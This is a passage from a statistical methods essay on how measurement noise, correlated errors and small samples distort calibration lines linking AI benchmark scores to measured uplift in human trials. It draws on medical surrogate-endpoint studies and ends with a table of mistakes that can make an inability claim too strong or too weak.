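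An analyst can get a finite interval by assuming the reliability is above some minimum. If 0.6 is the lowest plausible value, dividing the earlier naive interval of −0.040 to 0.088 by 0.6 gives a cautious range of −0.067 to 0.147. The minimum has to come from tests of the benchmark, because five anchors can't establish it.

Hierarchical models always produce an answer, even with few studies, but their assumptions then strongly influence it. Jackson and colleagues analysed six colorectal cancer trials, comparing effects on progression-free survival (how long patients live without the cancer getting worse) with effects on overall survival. Only one trial had a known error correlation, 0.513, so they used that value for all six. The method without priors gave a slope of 0.78 (95 percent interval 0.42 to 1.13), and the Bayesian method gave 0.68 (−0.13 to 1.37).

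The first interval excludes zero mainly because the method estimated the scatter as zero and then treated that estimate as exact. The Bayesian analysis also allowed for larger values. Jackson and colleagues, whose own method needs no priors, accept that the Bayesian approach can reasonably claim to describe the uncertainty better when there are so few studies. With five anchors, a developer should prefer the wider Bayesian interval and show how it changes with different priors.

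### Corrected correlations above 1

Spearman's formula can also be reversed. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives the true correlation, which in the running example is 0.51/0.57 = 0.89.

With few anchors, the corrected correlation is often greater than 1, which is impossible. This would happen whenever the observed correlation is above 0.57, as it would be in nearly half of all five-model samples. An observed correlation of 0.80, for example, would become 1.39. The formula assumes that the correlation and the reliabilities are those of the whole population, but the correlation in a small sample can be much higher than the population's by chance.

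A corrected value above 1 can also mean that the reliabilities are too low, perhaps because an analyst estimated them on closely matched models and applied them to a more varied group. Correlated errors can also push the value above 1, because they raise the observed correlation while the formula assumes that all noise lowers it. In the running example, an error correlation of 0.5 would produce a corrected value of 1.19 even with an unlimited number of anchors.

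If the result is above 1, the analyst should report it with its interval, which will usually be very wide, and check the assumptions about the errors. Rounding the result down to 1 and calling the benchmark a perfect predictor would be a serious mistake.

### Blood pressure and stroke

In *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012) related the reduction in strokes to the reduction in blood pressure across 18 trials of blood pressure drugs. They did not know how reliable the blood pressure differences were, so they repeated the analysis with corrections based on several assumed reliabilities.

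| Assumed reliability | Systolic slope | Systolic R-squared | Diastolic slope | Diastolic R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.020 | 0.37 | 0.045 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.41 | 0.050 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.46 | 0.057 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 0.52 | 0.065 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.033 | 0.61 | 0.076 | 0.96 |

The slopes and R-squared values appear to be the first row's values divided by the assumed reliability. At a reliability of 0.5, the diastolic R-squared would exceed 1, which is impossible. The data therefore put a rough lower limit on the reliability, but they don't determine which higher value is right.

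Lassere and colleagues graded blood pressure on a scale for surrogate endpoints, and lowering the assumed reliability from 1.0 to 0.9 raised the grade for systolic pressure from C to B+ and for diastolic pressure from B+ to A. They based the assumed values on published studies, in which reliabilities ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. But the average for a large group of patients is much more reliable than a single reading. If individual changes in systolic pressure had an SD of 15 mmHg, a trial with 400 people in each group would measure the difference between the groups with a standard error of about 1 mmHg. These differences had an SD of 6.6 mmHg across the trials, so the reliability would be about 0.97. The lowest values in the table are hard to justify on these grounds.

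The p-value for the systolic slope also fell, from 0.010 at a reliability of 1.0 to 0.002 at 0.6. The lower p-value isn't stronger evidence, because assuming worse measurements can't make a relation more certain. Dividing the slope and its standard error by a known ratio leaves the p-value unchanged.

The surrogate threshold effect, another of their measures, changed less. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets researchers predict a benefit in a new trial, allowing for the uncertainty of the prediction. For systolic pressure, it fell from 7.4 to 5.9 mmHg over the whole range of reliabilities. For deaths from cardiovascular disease, where the relation was weak, the researchers found no threshold with or without a correction.

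### Sarcoma trials

A correction can also make a relation look weaker. *Surrogate endpoints in advanced sarcoma trials* (Savina, Litière and colleagues, 2018) analysed data from 2,846 patients with advanced soft-tissue cancers, in 14 trials that were treated as 15. It tested whether treatment effects on progression-free survival could predict treatment effects on overall survival, first with an ordinary weighted regression and then with a model that allowed for errors in both effects. The table shows the R-squared values for progression-free survival over 12 months, with 95 percent intervals.

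| Patients and trials | Weighted regression | Errors in both effects |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, 15 trials | 0.33 (0.00 to 0.60) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.05) |
| First-line chemotherapy, 11 trials | 0.39 (0.00 to 0.66) | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.86) |
| Leiomyosarcoma, 14 trials | 0.59 (0.16 to 0.75) | 0.91 (0.00 to 1.00) |

In the first two rows, the correction removed most or all of the apparent relation, possibly because the errors were correlated. A death counts in both outcomes, so chance differences in deaths move both effects in the same direction, much as Long and colleagues found in cancer screening trials. However, the second model also estimated the treatment effects differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction.

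The interval of 0.00 to 0.05 in the first row looks far too narrow for 15 trials. With four fewer trials, its upper end rises to 0.86. For leiomyosarcoma, a cancer of smooth muscle, the interval covers every possible value, even though the corrected R-squared looks excellent. Savina and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using progression-free survival in place of overall survival in late-stage trials. That seems right whichever column is used.

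*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020) notes that this kind of two-stage model is often difficult to use because the software fails to reach a stable solution or can't estimate the adjustment for error. It offers an alternative that fits all the patients' data in one step. The equivalent for AI models would be to analyse individual benchmark answers and trial participants together, which requires access to the raw data.

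### Comparisons between methods

Bujkiewicz and colleagues compared several models on 25 multiple sclerosis trials. They left out each trial's effect on disability in turn and predicted it from the effect on relapses. The models' point predictions were about equally accurate, but their intervals for the true effect differed greatly in width and were narrowest for a simple regression that ignored both the scatter and the error in the surrogate.

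| Model | Width of the interval compared with the simple regression |
|---|---|
| Regression with scatter | almost 2 times |
| Daniels–Hughes model | 2.44 times |
| Model with normally distributed true effects | 2.95 times |

Including the scatter made the largest difference, before the model allowed for any error in the surrogate. In 1,000 simulations based on these trials, the simple regression's intervals contained the true effect least often. The Daniels–Hughes model performed better than the normal model when the new trial differed greatly from the earlier ones.

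The narrow intervals could have led to a wrong conclusion in a second set of trials, on stomach cancer. For one trial, the regressions that treated the surrogate as exact predicted a statistically significant survival benefit, but the observed benefit was only borderline significant. The models that allowed for error in the surrogate did not predict a significant benefit. This suggests that the main advantage of a fuller model for a calibration line may be a realistic interval around the predicted uplift, even if the prediction itself barely changes.

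The choice of model is still open. In *A comparison of the performance of 6 surrogacy models*, Vickers (2025) notes that researchers often present only one model and recommends comparing several. He shows the value of comparing the models' predictions and prediction intervals using two sets of cancer trials, one of 34 trials with a moderate relation and one of 14 with a strong relation.

In *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, an expert task force on health economics concluded that the best approach is to model treatment effects on the surrogate and the final outcome jointly, allowing for measurement errors and the correlations within each study. It also found that few submissions to the bodies that assess new treatments had validated their surrogates rigorously. When data are limited, it suggests Bayesian models that borrow information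 from other treatments or diseases. A developer with five biology anchors could similarly borrow from cyberattack trials, but only by assuming that benchmark scores and uplift are related in a similar way in both fields.

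## How ignored noise changes an inability conclusion

Suppose a developer in the running example tests a new AI model, gets a benchmark score of 75, and wants to claim that the model's uplift is below the harm threshold of 1.5. The naive line predicts an uplift of 0.8 + 25 × 0.024 = 1.40, so the model passes. The true line predicts 0.8 + 25 × 0.03 = 1.55, so the model fails. However, the true line is not always the right one to use.

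### When to correct before predicting

The naive line predicts uplift correctly if the new model comes from the same population as the anchors and its score is equally noisy. A model from that population that scores 75 probably had some good luck, and its expected true score is 50 + 0.80 × 25 = 70. The true line gives an uplift of 1.40 at a true score of 70. The naive line gives the same uplift at an observed score of 75 because its flatter slope already adjusts for luck. A developer who corrects the slope but not the score gets 1.55, which is too high because the score still includes that luck.

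Doctors see the same effect when they select patients for a high reading. The statistician Martin Bland describes an Australian trial that enrolled people with mildly raised blood pressure. In the placebo group, average diastolic pressure fell from 100.4 mmHg at screening to 93.9 during the trial.

If the new model comes from a different population, the developer should first estimate its true score and then use the true slope:

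estimated true score = population mean + reliability ratio × (observed score − population mean)

predicted uplift = 0.8 + 0.03 × (estimated true score − 50)

The population here is the group of AI models that the new model belongs to, such as its generation. In the table, each group is assumed to have the same spread of true scores as the anchors, so the reliability ratio stays at 0.80.

| Average true score of the new model's group | Estimated true score | Predicted uplift | Risk ratio |
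|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (same as the anchors) | 70 | 1.40 | 4.1 |
| 65 | 73 | 1.49 | 4.4 |
| 75 | 75 | 1.55 | 4.7 |

The harm threshold is a ratio of about 4.5, so the same score of 75 can fall on either side of it.

Developers can estimate a group's average from its members' benchmark scores, because the errors largely cancel out. With eight models, the standard error of that average would be about 4 points. This is precise enough, because each point of error in the average changes the predicted uplift by only 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006.

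Choosing the group is harder. A generation that includes small, cheap models will have a lower average than one that includes only the largest, and no formula determines which grouping is correct. The estimate also depends on how widely true scores vary within the group. If the generation averages 65 but its true scores have an SD of only 4 points, the reliability ratio is 0.39, the estimated true score is 69 and the predicted uplift is 1.37.

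The noise in the new score can also differ from the noise in the old ones. If the new model belongs with the anchors but the developer averages ten runs, the error variance falls from 25 to 16, and a score of 75 implies an uplift of 1.45. If the test instead has half as many items, the error variance is 50 and the predicted uplift is 1.30. The naive line gives 1.40 in both cases, so it understates uplift when the developer averages runs and overstates it when the test is shorter.

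In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings on the performance of prediction*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated this problem for medical prediction models. They fitted each model on 2,000 patients, applied it to another 2,000, and calculated a calibration slope. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread correctly. Below 1, they are too extreme, and above 1, they are too close to the average.

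When the random errors were equally large in both groups, the slope was 1.0, however noisy the measurements were. It fell to 0.38 when the new measurements were noisier and rose to 3.1 when they were more precise. The effects are this large because some simulated errors had four times the SD of others. In the running example, the slope would be 1.25 for exact new scores and 0.83 for scores from half as many items.

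More precise new measurements also made the models better at separating patients who had the outcome from those who did not, even though the predicted risks were wrong. Similarly, if a developer improved its benchmark, the new scores could rank AI models more accurately while the old line gave the wrong uplift for each. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) propose estimating the effect of an expected change in measurement before a prediction model goes into use (*Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*).

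### The statistical dispute

Most work on regression dilution aims to estimate the true slope. Frost and Thompson (2000), in *Correcting for regression dilution bias*, compared six ways to estimate the correction factor for a flattened slope. Nicholas Longford replied in *Correspondence* (2001) by pointing to other methods that model the predictor's variation within the regression, leaving no bias to correct.

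Neither approach is needed if the only aim is to predict an outcome from another measurement of the same kind. Kukush and Senko (2020), in *Prediction in polynomial errors-in-variables models*, prove that ordinary least squares approaches the best possible prediction as the data grow, even though its slope is wrong. They call the corrected estimates useless for this purpose. Their proof covers polynomial curves as well as straight lines, but it requires normally distributed true scores and errors. The new measurement's error must also match the errors in the original data.

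Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, argue against simply studying how the outcome depends on the noisy predictor, because this ignores what the analyst knows about how that predictor relates to the true one. Using that knowledge substantially improved predictions in their numerical experiments.

Much of this disagreement disappears when the calibration line is straight and the scores are normally distributed. The relation between uplift and observed score is then also a straight line, and ordinary least squares estimates it directly. Jiang and Ma's argument is stronger when uplift rises suddenly at some level of ability, because noise makes the rise look gradual and an analyst who knows the shape of the true curve can partly recover it.

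Jiang and Ma also show that a prediction requires knowing the distribution of true scores, as well as the true relation and the size of the errors. This is why the table above gives three answers for one observed score.

In simulations of treatment decisions, *Measurement error and precision medicine (2019)* found that correcting for measurement error made little difference when doctors had only noisy measurements and saw them for one new patient at a time. Correction led to much better decisions when doctors had more information, such as the true values. A developer who tests a new model much more thoroughly than the anchors comes close to knowing its true value, as in the second case.

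Correction is also necessary when estimating the effect of a change in ability. If further training raises a model's true score by 10 points, its expected uplift rises by 0.30, but the naive slope gives only 0.24.

### A model stronger than every anchor

Inability claims matter most for new frontier models, which are often stronger than any model tested in an uplift trial. In the running example, the highest of five anchors would score about 63 on average, so a score of 75 would be well above the range of the data.

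Kukush and Senko's result doesn't justify using the naive line here. Treating the new model as a random draw from the anchors' population would attribute 5 of its 25 points above the mean to luck. But if its developer used far more computing power, and other models of its generation also score around 75, there is little reason to expect its true score to be 70. The developer should use the generation's average and the true slope, which gives 1.55.

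Some shrinkage may still be appropriate. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and reports the one with the highest score, noise has probably raised that score more than the others. The developer should shrink it towards the average of the ten versions, which may be far above the average of the anchors.

Even with the true slope, extrapolation is accurate only if the line continues beyond the last anchor. If the slope doubled to 0.06 above a true score of 65, a model with a true score of 75 would have an uplift of 0.8 + 15 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.06 = 1.85, a ratio of 6.4. Five anchors with scores up to 63 would give almost no sign of this change, and no correction for noise could reveal it.

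### Errors above and below the anchors' mean

A line with the wrong slope is too high on one side of the anchors' mean and too low on the other. The next table compares three lines at the same true scores. One is too flat because of noise in the benchmark, and another is too steep because the errors in the benchmark and the trial have a correlation of 0.5.

| True score | True uplift | Flattened line (0.024) | Steepened line (0.032) |
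|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.76 |

The flattened line overstates the danger from weak models and understates it for strong ones. This is bad for safety, since weak models would usually pass anyway. The steepened line overstates the danger from strong models, which is cautious, but understates it for weak ones.

Correlated errors also distort predictions for models that belong with the anchors. Kukush and Senko distinguish between predicting a new measured outcome and predicting the true one. The steepened line predicts 1.60 for an observed score of 75. That would be the best prediction of what another trial with the same shared error would find. To predict true uplift, the analyst has to subtract the shared part:

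1.60 − (1/125) × 25 = 1.40

An analyst who noticed the noise but not the correlation would divide the line's slope by 0.80. This would increase the error, giving an uplift of 2.00 at a true score of 80 instead of the correct 1.70.

Berglund (2012), in *Regression dilution bias*, mentions a dispute over this assumption. The Intersalt study corrected the relation between urinary salt and blood pressure for noise in the salt measurements, and critics doubted that the errors in the two measures were unrelated. *Inflation in epidemiology* objected that many readers had to take the validity of the corrections on trust, and that a second set of corrected estimates had replaced the first. A developer can avoid this problem by publishing the uncorrected line, the error variances and the assumed correlation between the errors, so that others can redo the calculation.

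Expert estimates can also flatten the line relating benchmark scores to harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks that convert scores on Cybench and BountyBench into estimated harm. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one of these models, and language models simulating experts supplied them more widely. The language models predicted less total risk than the humans, and the gap grew as the benchmark tasks became harder.

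If the humans' estimates were closer to the truth, a line drawn from the language models' estimates would be too low and too flat, and would understate harm most for the strongest AI models. The language models' stated uncertainty was also lower than the humans', especially at high levels of capability. The human experts disagreed more about uplift as the tasks became harder, so their estimates are least certain where a cut-off for severe harm is likely to be. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

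### Three cut-off scores

To set one pass mark for all models, a developer has to find the score at which predicted uplift reaches the threshold of 1.5. That score is 50 + 0.7/0.024 = 79.2 on the naive line and 50 + 0.7/0.03 = 73.3 on the true line.

In a generation with an average true score of 75, about a fifth of models would score between these two marks, and anyone using the naive cut-off would conclude that none of them could cause the harm. Allowing for luck, the right cut-off for observed scores is 72.9 for that generation, 75.4 for a generation with an average true score of 65, and the naive 79.2 for models like the anchors.

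Since the cut-off is a score, an analyst might think it more natural to predict score from uplift. This is reverse regression. Its slope is the covariance divided by the variance of observed uplift, 3/0.2725 = 11.0 points for each unit of uplift, so the cut-off is

50 + 0.7 × 11.0 = 57.7

This is more than 20 points below the naive cut-off, from the same data. Uplift is now the predictor, so the anchor error causes dilution. Models with a measured uplift of 1.5 have an average true uplift of only 1.09, because chance inflated many of the measurements. Their average benchmark score is 57.7. Models with a true uplift of 1.5 have an average score of 68.7, which is still below 73.3 because some of them reached that uplift through scatter rather than high scores.

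For an inability argument, the developer needs to estimate uplift from a known score, which reverse regression does not do. Models from the anchors' population with an observed score of 57.7 have an average uplift of 0.98, a ratio of 2.7, so many models well below the threshold would fail at this cut-off.

The order of the three cut-offs depends on the threshold. If the developer considered a doubling of the success rate unacceptable, the threshold would be 0.69, below the anchors' average uplift of 0.8.

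| Method | Cut-off for a ratio of 4.5 | Cut-off for a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive line | 79.2 | 45.5 |
| True line | 73.3 | 46.4 |
| Reverse regression | 57.7 | 48.8 |

With the lower threshold, the naive line gives the strictest cut-off and reverse regression the most lenient. An analyst can't make a calibration cautious just by choosing the method that gave the lowest cut-off in another case.

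None of these scores is a safe pass mark, because they are all based on average uplift. Of the models from the anchors' population that score exactly 79.2, about half have an uplift above the threshold. Benchmark error and the scatter make their true uplift vary around the prediction with an SD of √(0.018 + 0.0225) = 0.20. Even if the developer knew the line exactly, it would have to set the pass mark at about 65 for only 5 percent of models with that score to exceed the threshold.

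### One claim with five anchors

No developer knows the line exactly. Suppose a developer has five anchor studies with the same errors as in the running example. Suppose also that the new model belongs to the same population, which is the most favourable case for the naive line. The developer claims that a model scoring 75 has an uplift of 1.40 and is therefore below the threshold.

The standard error of the line at a score X is

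SE = √(residual variance × (1/n + (X − mean)² / ((n − 1) × variance of X)))

The first term in the brackets reflects uncertainty about the height of the line at the mean, and the second reflects uncertainty about its slope, which matters more as the score moves away from the mean. At 75, the calculation is

SE = √(0.2005 × (1/5 + 25²/(4 × 125))) = √(0.2005 × 1.45) = 0.54

A claim of inability only needs an upper limit, so the developer can use a one-sided 95 percent limit. With three degrees of freedom, this is 2.35 standard errors above the estimate:

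1.40 + 2.35 × 0.54 = 2.67

The data are therefore compatible with a model that makes people about 14 times as likely to succeed. The estimate is only 0.19 standard errors below the threshold, so the five trials provide almost no evidence about whether the model is above or below it.

The next table shows how the limit changes with better evidence, and the highest score that would keep it below 1.5. These figures hold if the means and variances in each sample equal their expected values.

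| Anchor studies | Upper limit at a score of 75 | Risk ratio | Highest score that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, as in the running example | 2.67 | 14 | 56 |
| Ten, as in the running example | 2.07 | 8 | 62 |
| Five, with no anchor error | 1.97 | 7 | 64 |
| Unlimited | 1.40 | 4.1 | 79 |

Noise in the trials accounts for more than half the distance between the estimate and the first limit. Even without that noise, five anchors could not support the claim for this model, though they could support one for a model that scored 55.

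The limits in the table apply to the average uplift of models with a given score. For one particular model, the limit in the first row would be about 2.75, because its true uplift may differ from the average. Even with unlimited anchors, a particular model with a score of 75 would have a 31 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. The standard prediction limit from statistical software would be 3.05, which is too high here because it also includes the error of a new trial, and no new trial is planned.

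The same formula gives an odd result for very weak models. With five anchors, the upper limit is above 1.5 for scores below about 23, because the data are compatible with a line that slopes downwards. A developer could reasonably rule out such a line by assuming that more capable models do not give less help, but it should state that assumption because the five points do not establish it.

If the new model belongs to a generation that averages 75, the estimate of 1.55 is already too high for the claim to hold, whatever the upper limit. With the corrected slope, the upper limit rises to about 3.1, a risk ratio of 22, even if the developer treats the reliability ratio of 0.80 as known.

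Berglund gives an example in which an uncertain reliability ratio widens the interval around the corrected slope. In data on insulin levels and insulin sensitivity, the uncorrected slope was −0.43, with a 95 percent interval from −0.47 to −0.39. When the correction used repeat measurements from only 2 percent of the participants, the slope was −0.57, with an interval from −0.78 to −0.36.

The corrected interval is more than five times as wide as the uncorrected one and extends to both weaker and stronger relations. For a developer trying to rule out high uplift, the stronger end is the one that matters, and its magnitude rose from 0.47 to 0.78. Frost and Thompson likewise say that the interval for a corrected slope should include the uncertainty in the correction factor, which can be substantial when the correction is large and repeat measurements are few.

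A developer could hide this uncertainty by testing the wrong hypothesis. If it tests whether the predicted uplift is significantly above 1.5, a small set of noisy trials will nearly always produce a non-significant result, and using fewer trials will make that result more likely. An inability claim needs evidence that uplift is below the threshold. If the developer tests for that instead, more noise makes the claim harder to support, as it should.

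### Low R-squared and good proxies

Noise can also make a good benchmark look uninformative. In the running example, it lowers R-squared from 0.80 to 0.26, and a critic who saw only the lower figure might conclude that a low score is weak evidence about harm.

But the trial results vary around the naive line with an SD of 0.45, while true uplift varies around it with an SD of only 0.20. If the developer knew the line, they would predict an uplift of 0.56 for a model from the anchors' population that scored 40. That is below the threshold by more than four and a half times the SD of true uplift, so the critic would be rejecting a sound inability argument.

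A developer can misuse the same R-squared of 0.26 by arguing that the benchmark is too weak to justify extra safeguards for a model that scores 85. Models from this population with that score have an average uplift of 1.64, and about 76 percent of them exceed the threshold, so dismissing the benchmark would make the model look safer than the evidence allows.

Comparing the R-squared values of different benchmarks can also be misleading. Suppose a second benchmark, for another kind of harm, has a true R-squared of only 0.50 and the same reliability of 0.80. If its anchor trials are large and have a reliability of 0.87, its observed R-squared will be 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.87 = 0.35. The second benchmark would look like the better proxy because its trials were more precise.

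Statistical significance is also a poor test of a benchmark when there are few anchors. With five anchors, the average slope is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, and significance requires 3.18. This benchmark would therefore usually produce a non-significant result, even though it is a good one.

### Null trials read as zero uplift

A trial that finds no significant effect can be weak evidence of inability, even when the conclusion doesn't depend on a calibration line. In the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6 percent of the control group completed the core sequence. If researchers repeated the trial with the same control rate and a model that doubled the success rate, they would miss the effect about three times in four. If the model multiplied the success rate by 4.5, they would still miss it about one time in ten.

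A null result should lower an estimate of uplift, but usually not to zero. Suppose a known calibration line predicts an uplift of 1.16, with an SD of 0.20, for a model that scores 65. Suppose also that a trial of that model gives the same result as the core sequence in the wet-lab trial, −0.24 with a standard error of 0.65. Weighting the prediction and the trial result by their precision gives a combined estimate of 1.04. The trial therefore lowers the expected ratio from 3.2 to 2.8, whereas an analyst who read it as proof of no effect would lower the ratio to 1.

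Entering null results as zero on the calibration plot can make an inability conclusion either easier or harder to reach. Suppose five anchor models have scores of 36, 43, 50, 57 and 64, and each trial has a standard error of 0.4. If every trial gives the average result for its score, the two weakest models have null results. Changing these to zero makes the line steeper and raises the predicted uplift at a score of 75 from 1.40 to 1.74.

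Suppose the trial of the strongest model also measures 0.74 instead of 1.14 by chance, which is not significant. The prediction at 75 is 1.03 if all results are entered as measured, but 0.70, half of the original 1.40, if all three null results are entered as zero. The developer would then appear to have a comfortable margin, mostly because of chance error in one trial of its strongest anchor.

Reading a null result as zero effect is most dangerous for the strongest anchors. The wet-lab trial tested models that were at the frontier when it began, but according to METR, four newer frontier models had come out by the time it ended. An inability claim about those newer models would have had to extrapolate from the trial, so any error in reading the trial would have carried over to the claim.

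According to the METR post, trials may also underestimate what people could do with a model in practice. Participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and outsiders may later build tools that make a model more useful. In the wet-lab trial, 40 percent of participants never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models diagnose failed experiments. It is unclear from the post whether this made a difference. If every trial understated real uplift by 0.2, the whole line would be 0.2 too low, and the prediction of 1.40 at a score of 75 should have been 1.60.

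### The direction of each mistake

The last column of the table describes a claim that a model scoring well above the anchors' mean cannot cause the harm. "Too strong" means the mistake makes the model look safer than the evidence supports. Mistakes that change the slope of the line usually have the opposite effect for models below the mean.

| Mistake | Immediate effect | Inability claim for a high-scoring model |
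|---|---|---|
| Using the naive line for a model from a stronger generation | Treats real ability as luck | Too strong |
| Using the naive line after a more precise test of the new model | Shrinks the score too much | Too strong |
| Using the naive line after a noisier test of the new model | Shrinks the score too little | Too weak |
| Correcting the slope but not the score, for a model like the anchors | Treats luck as ability | Too weak |
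| Ignoring a strong positive correlation between benchmark and trial errors | Line too steep | Too weak |
| Ignoring a negative correlation between these errors | Line too flat | Too strong |
| Setting a high-harm cut-off by reverse regression | Cut-off too low | Too weak |
| Comparing the best estimate with the threshold, without an upper limit | Ignores uncertainty in the line | Too strong |
| Treating noisy trials as exact when calculating the limit | Upper limit too low | Too strong |
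| Dismissing a high score because R-squared is low | Discards evidence of danger | Too strong |
| Entering null results for weak anchors as zero | Line lower but steeper | Often too weak |
| Entering a null result for the strongest anchor as zero | Line too low at high scores | Too strong |
| Using trials that understate practical uplift | Whole line too low | Too strong |
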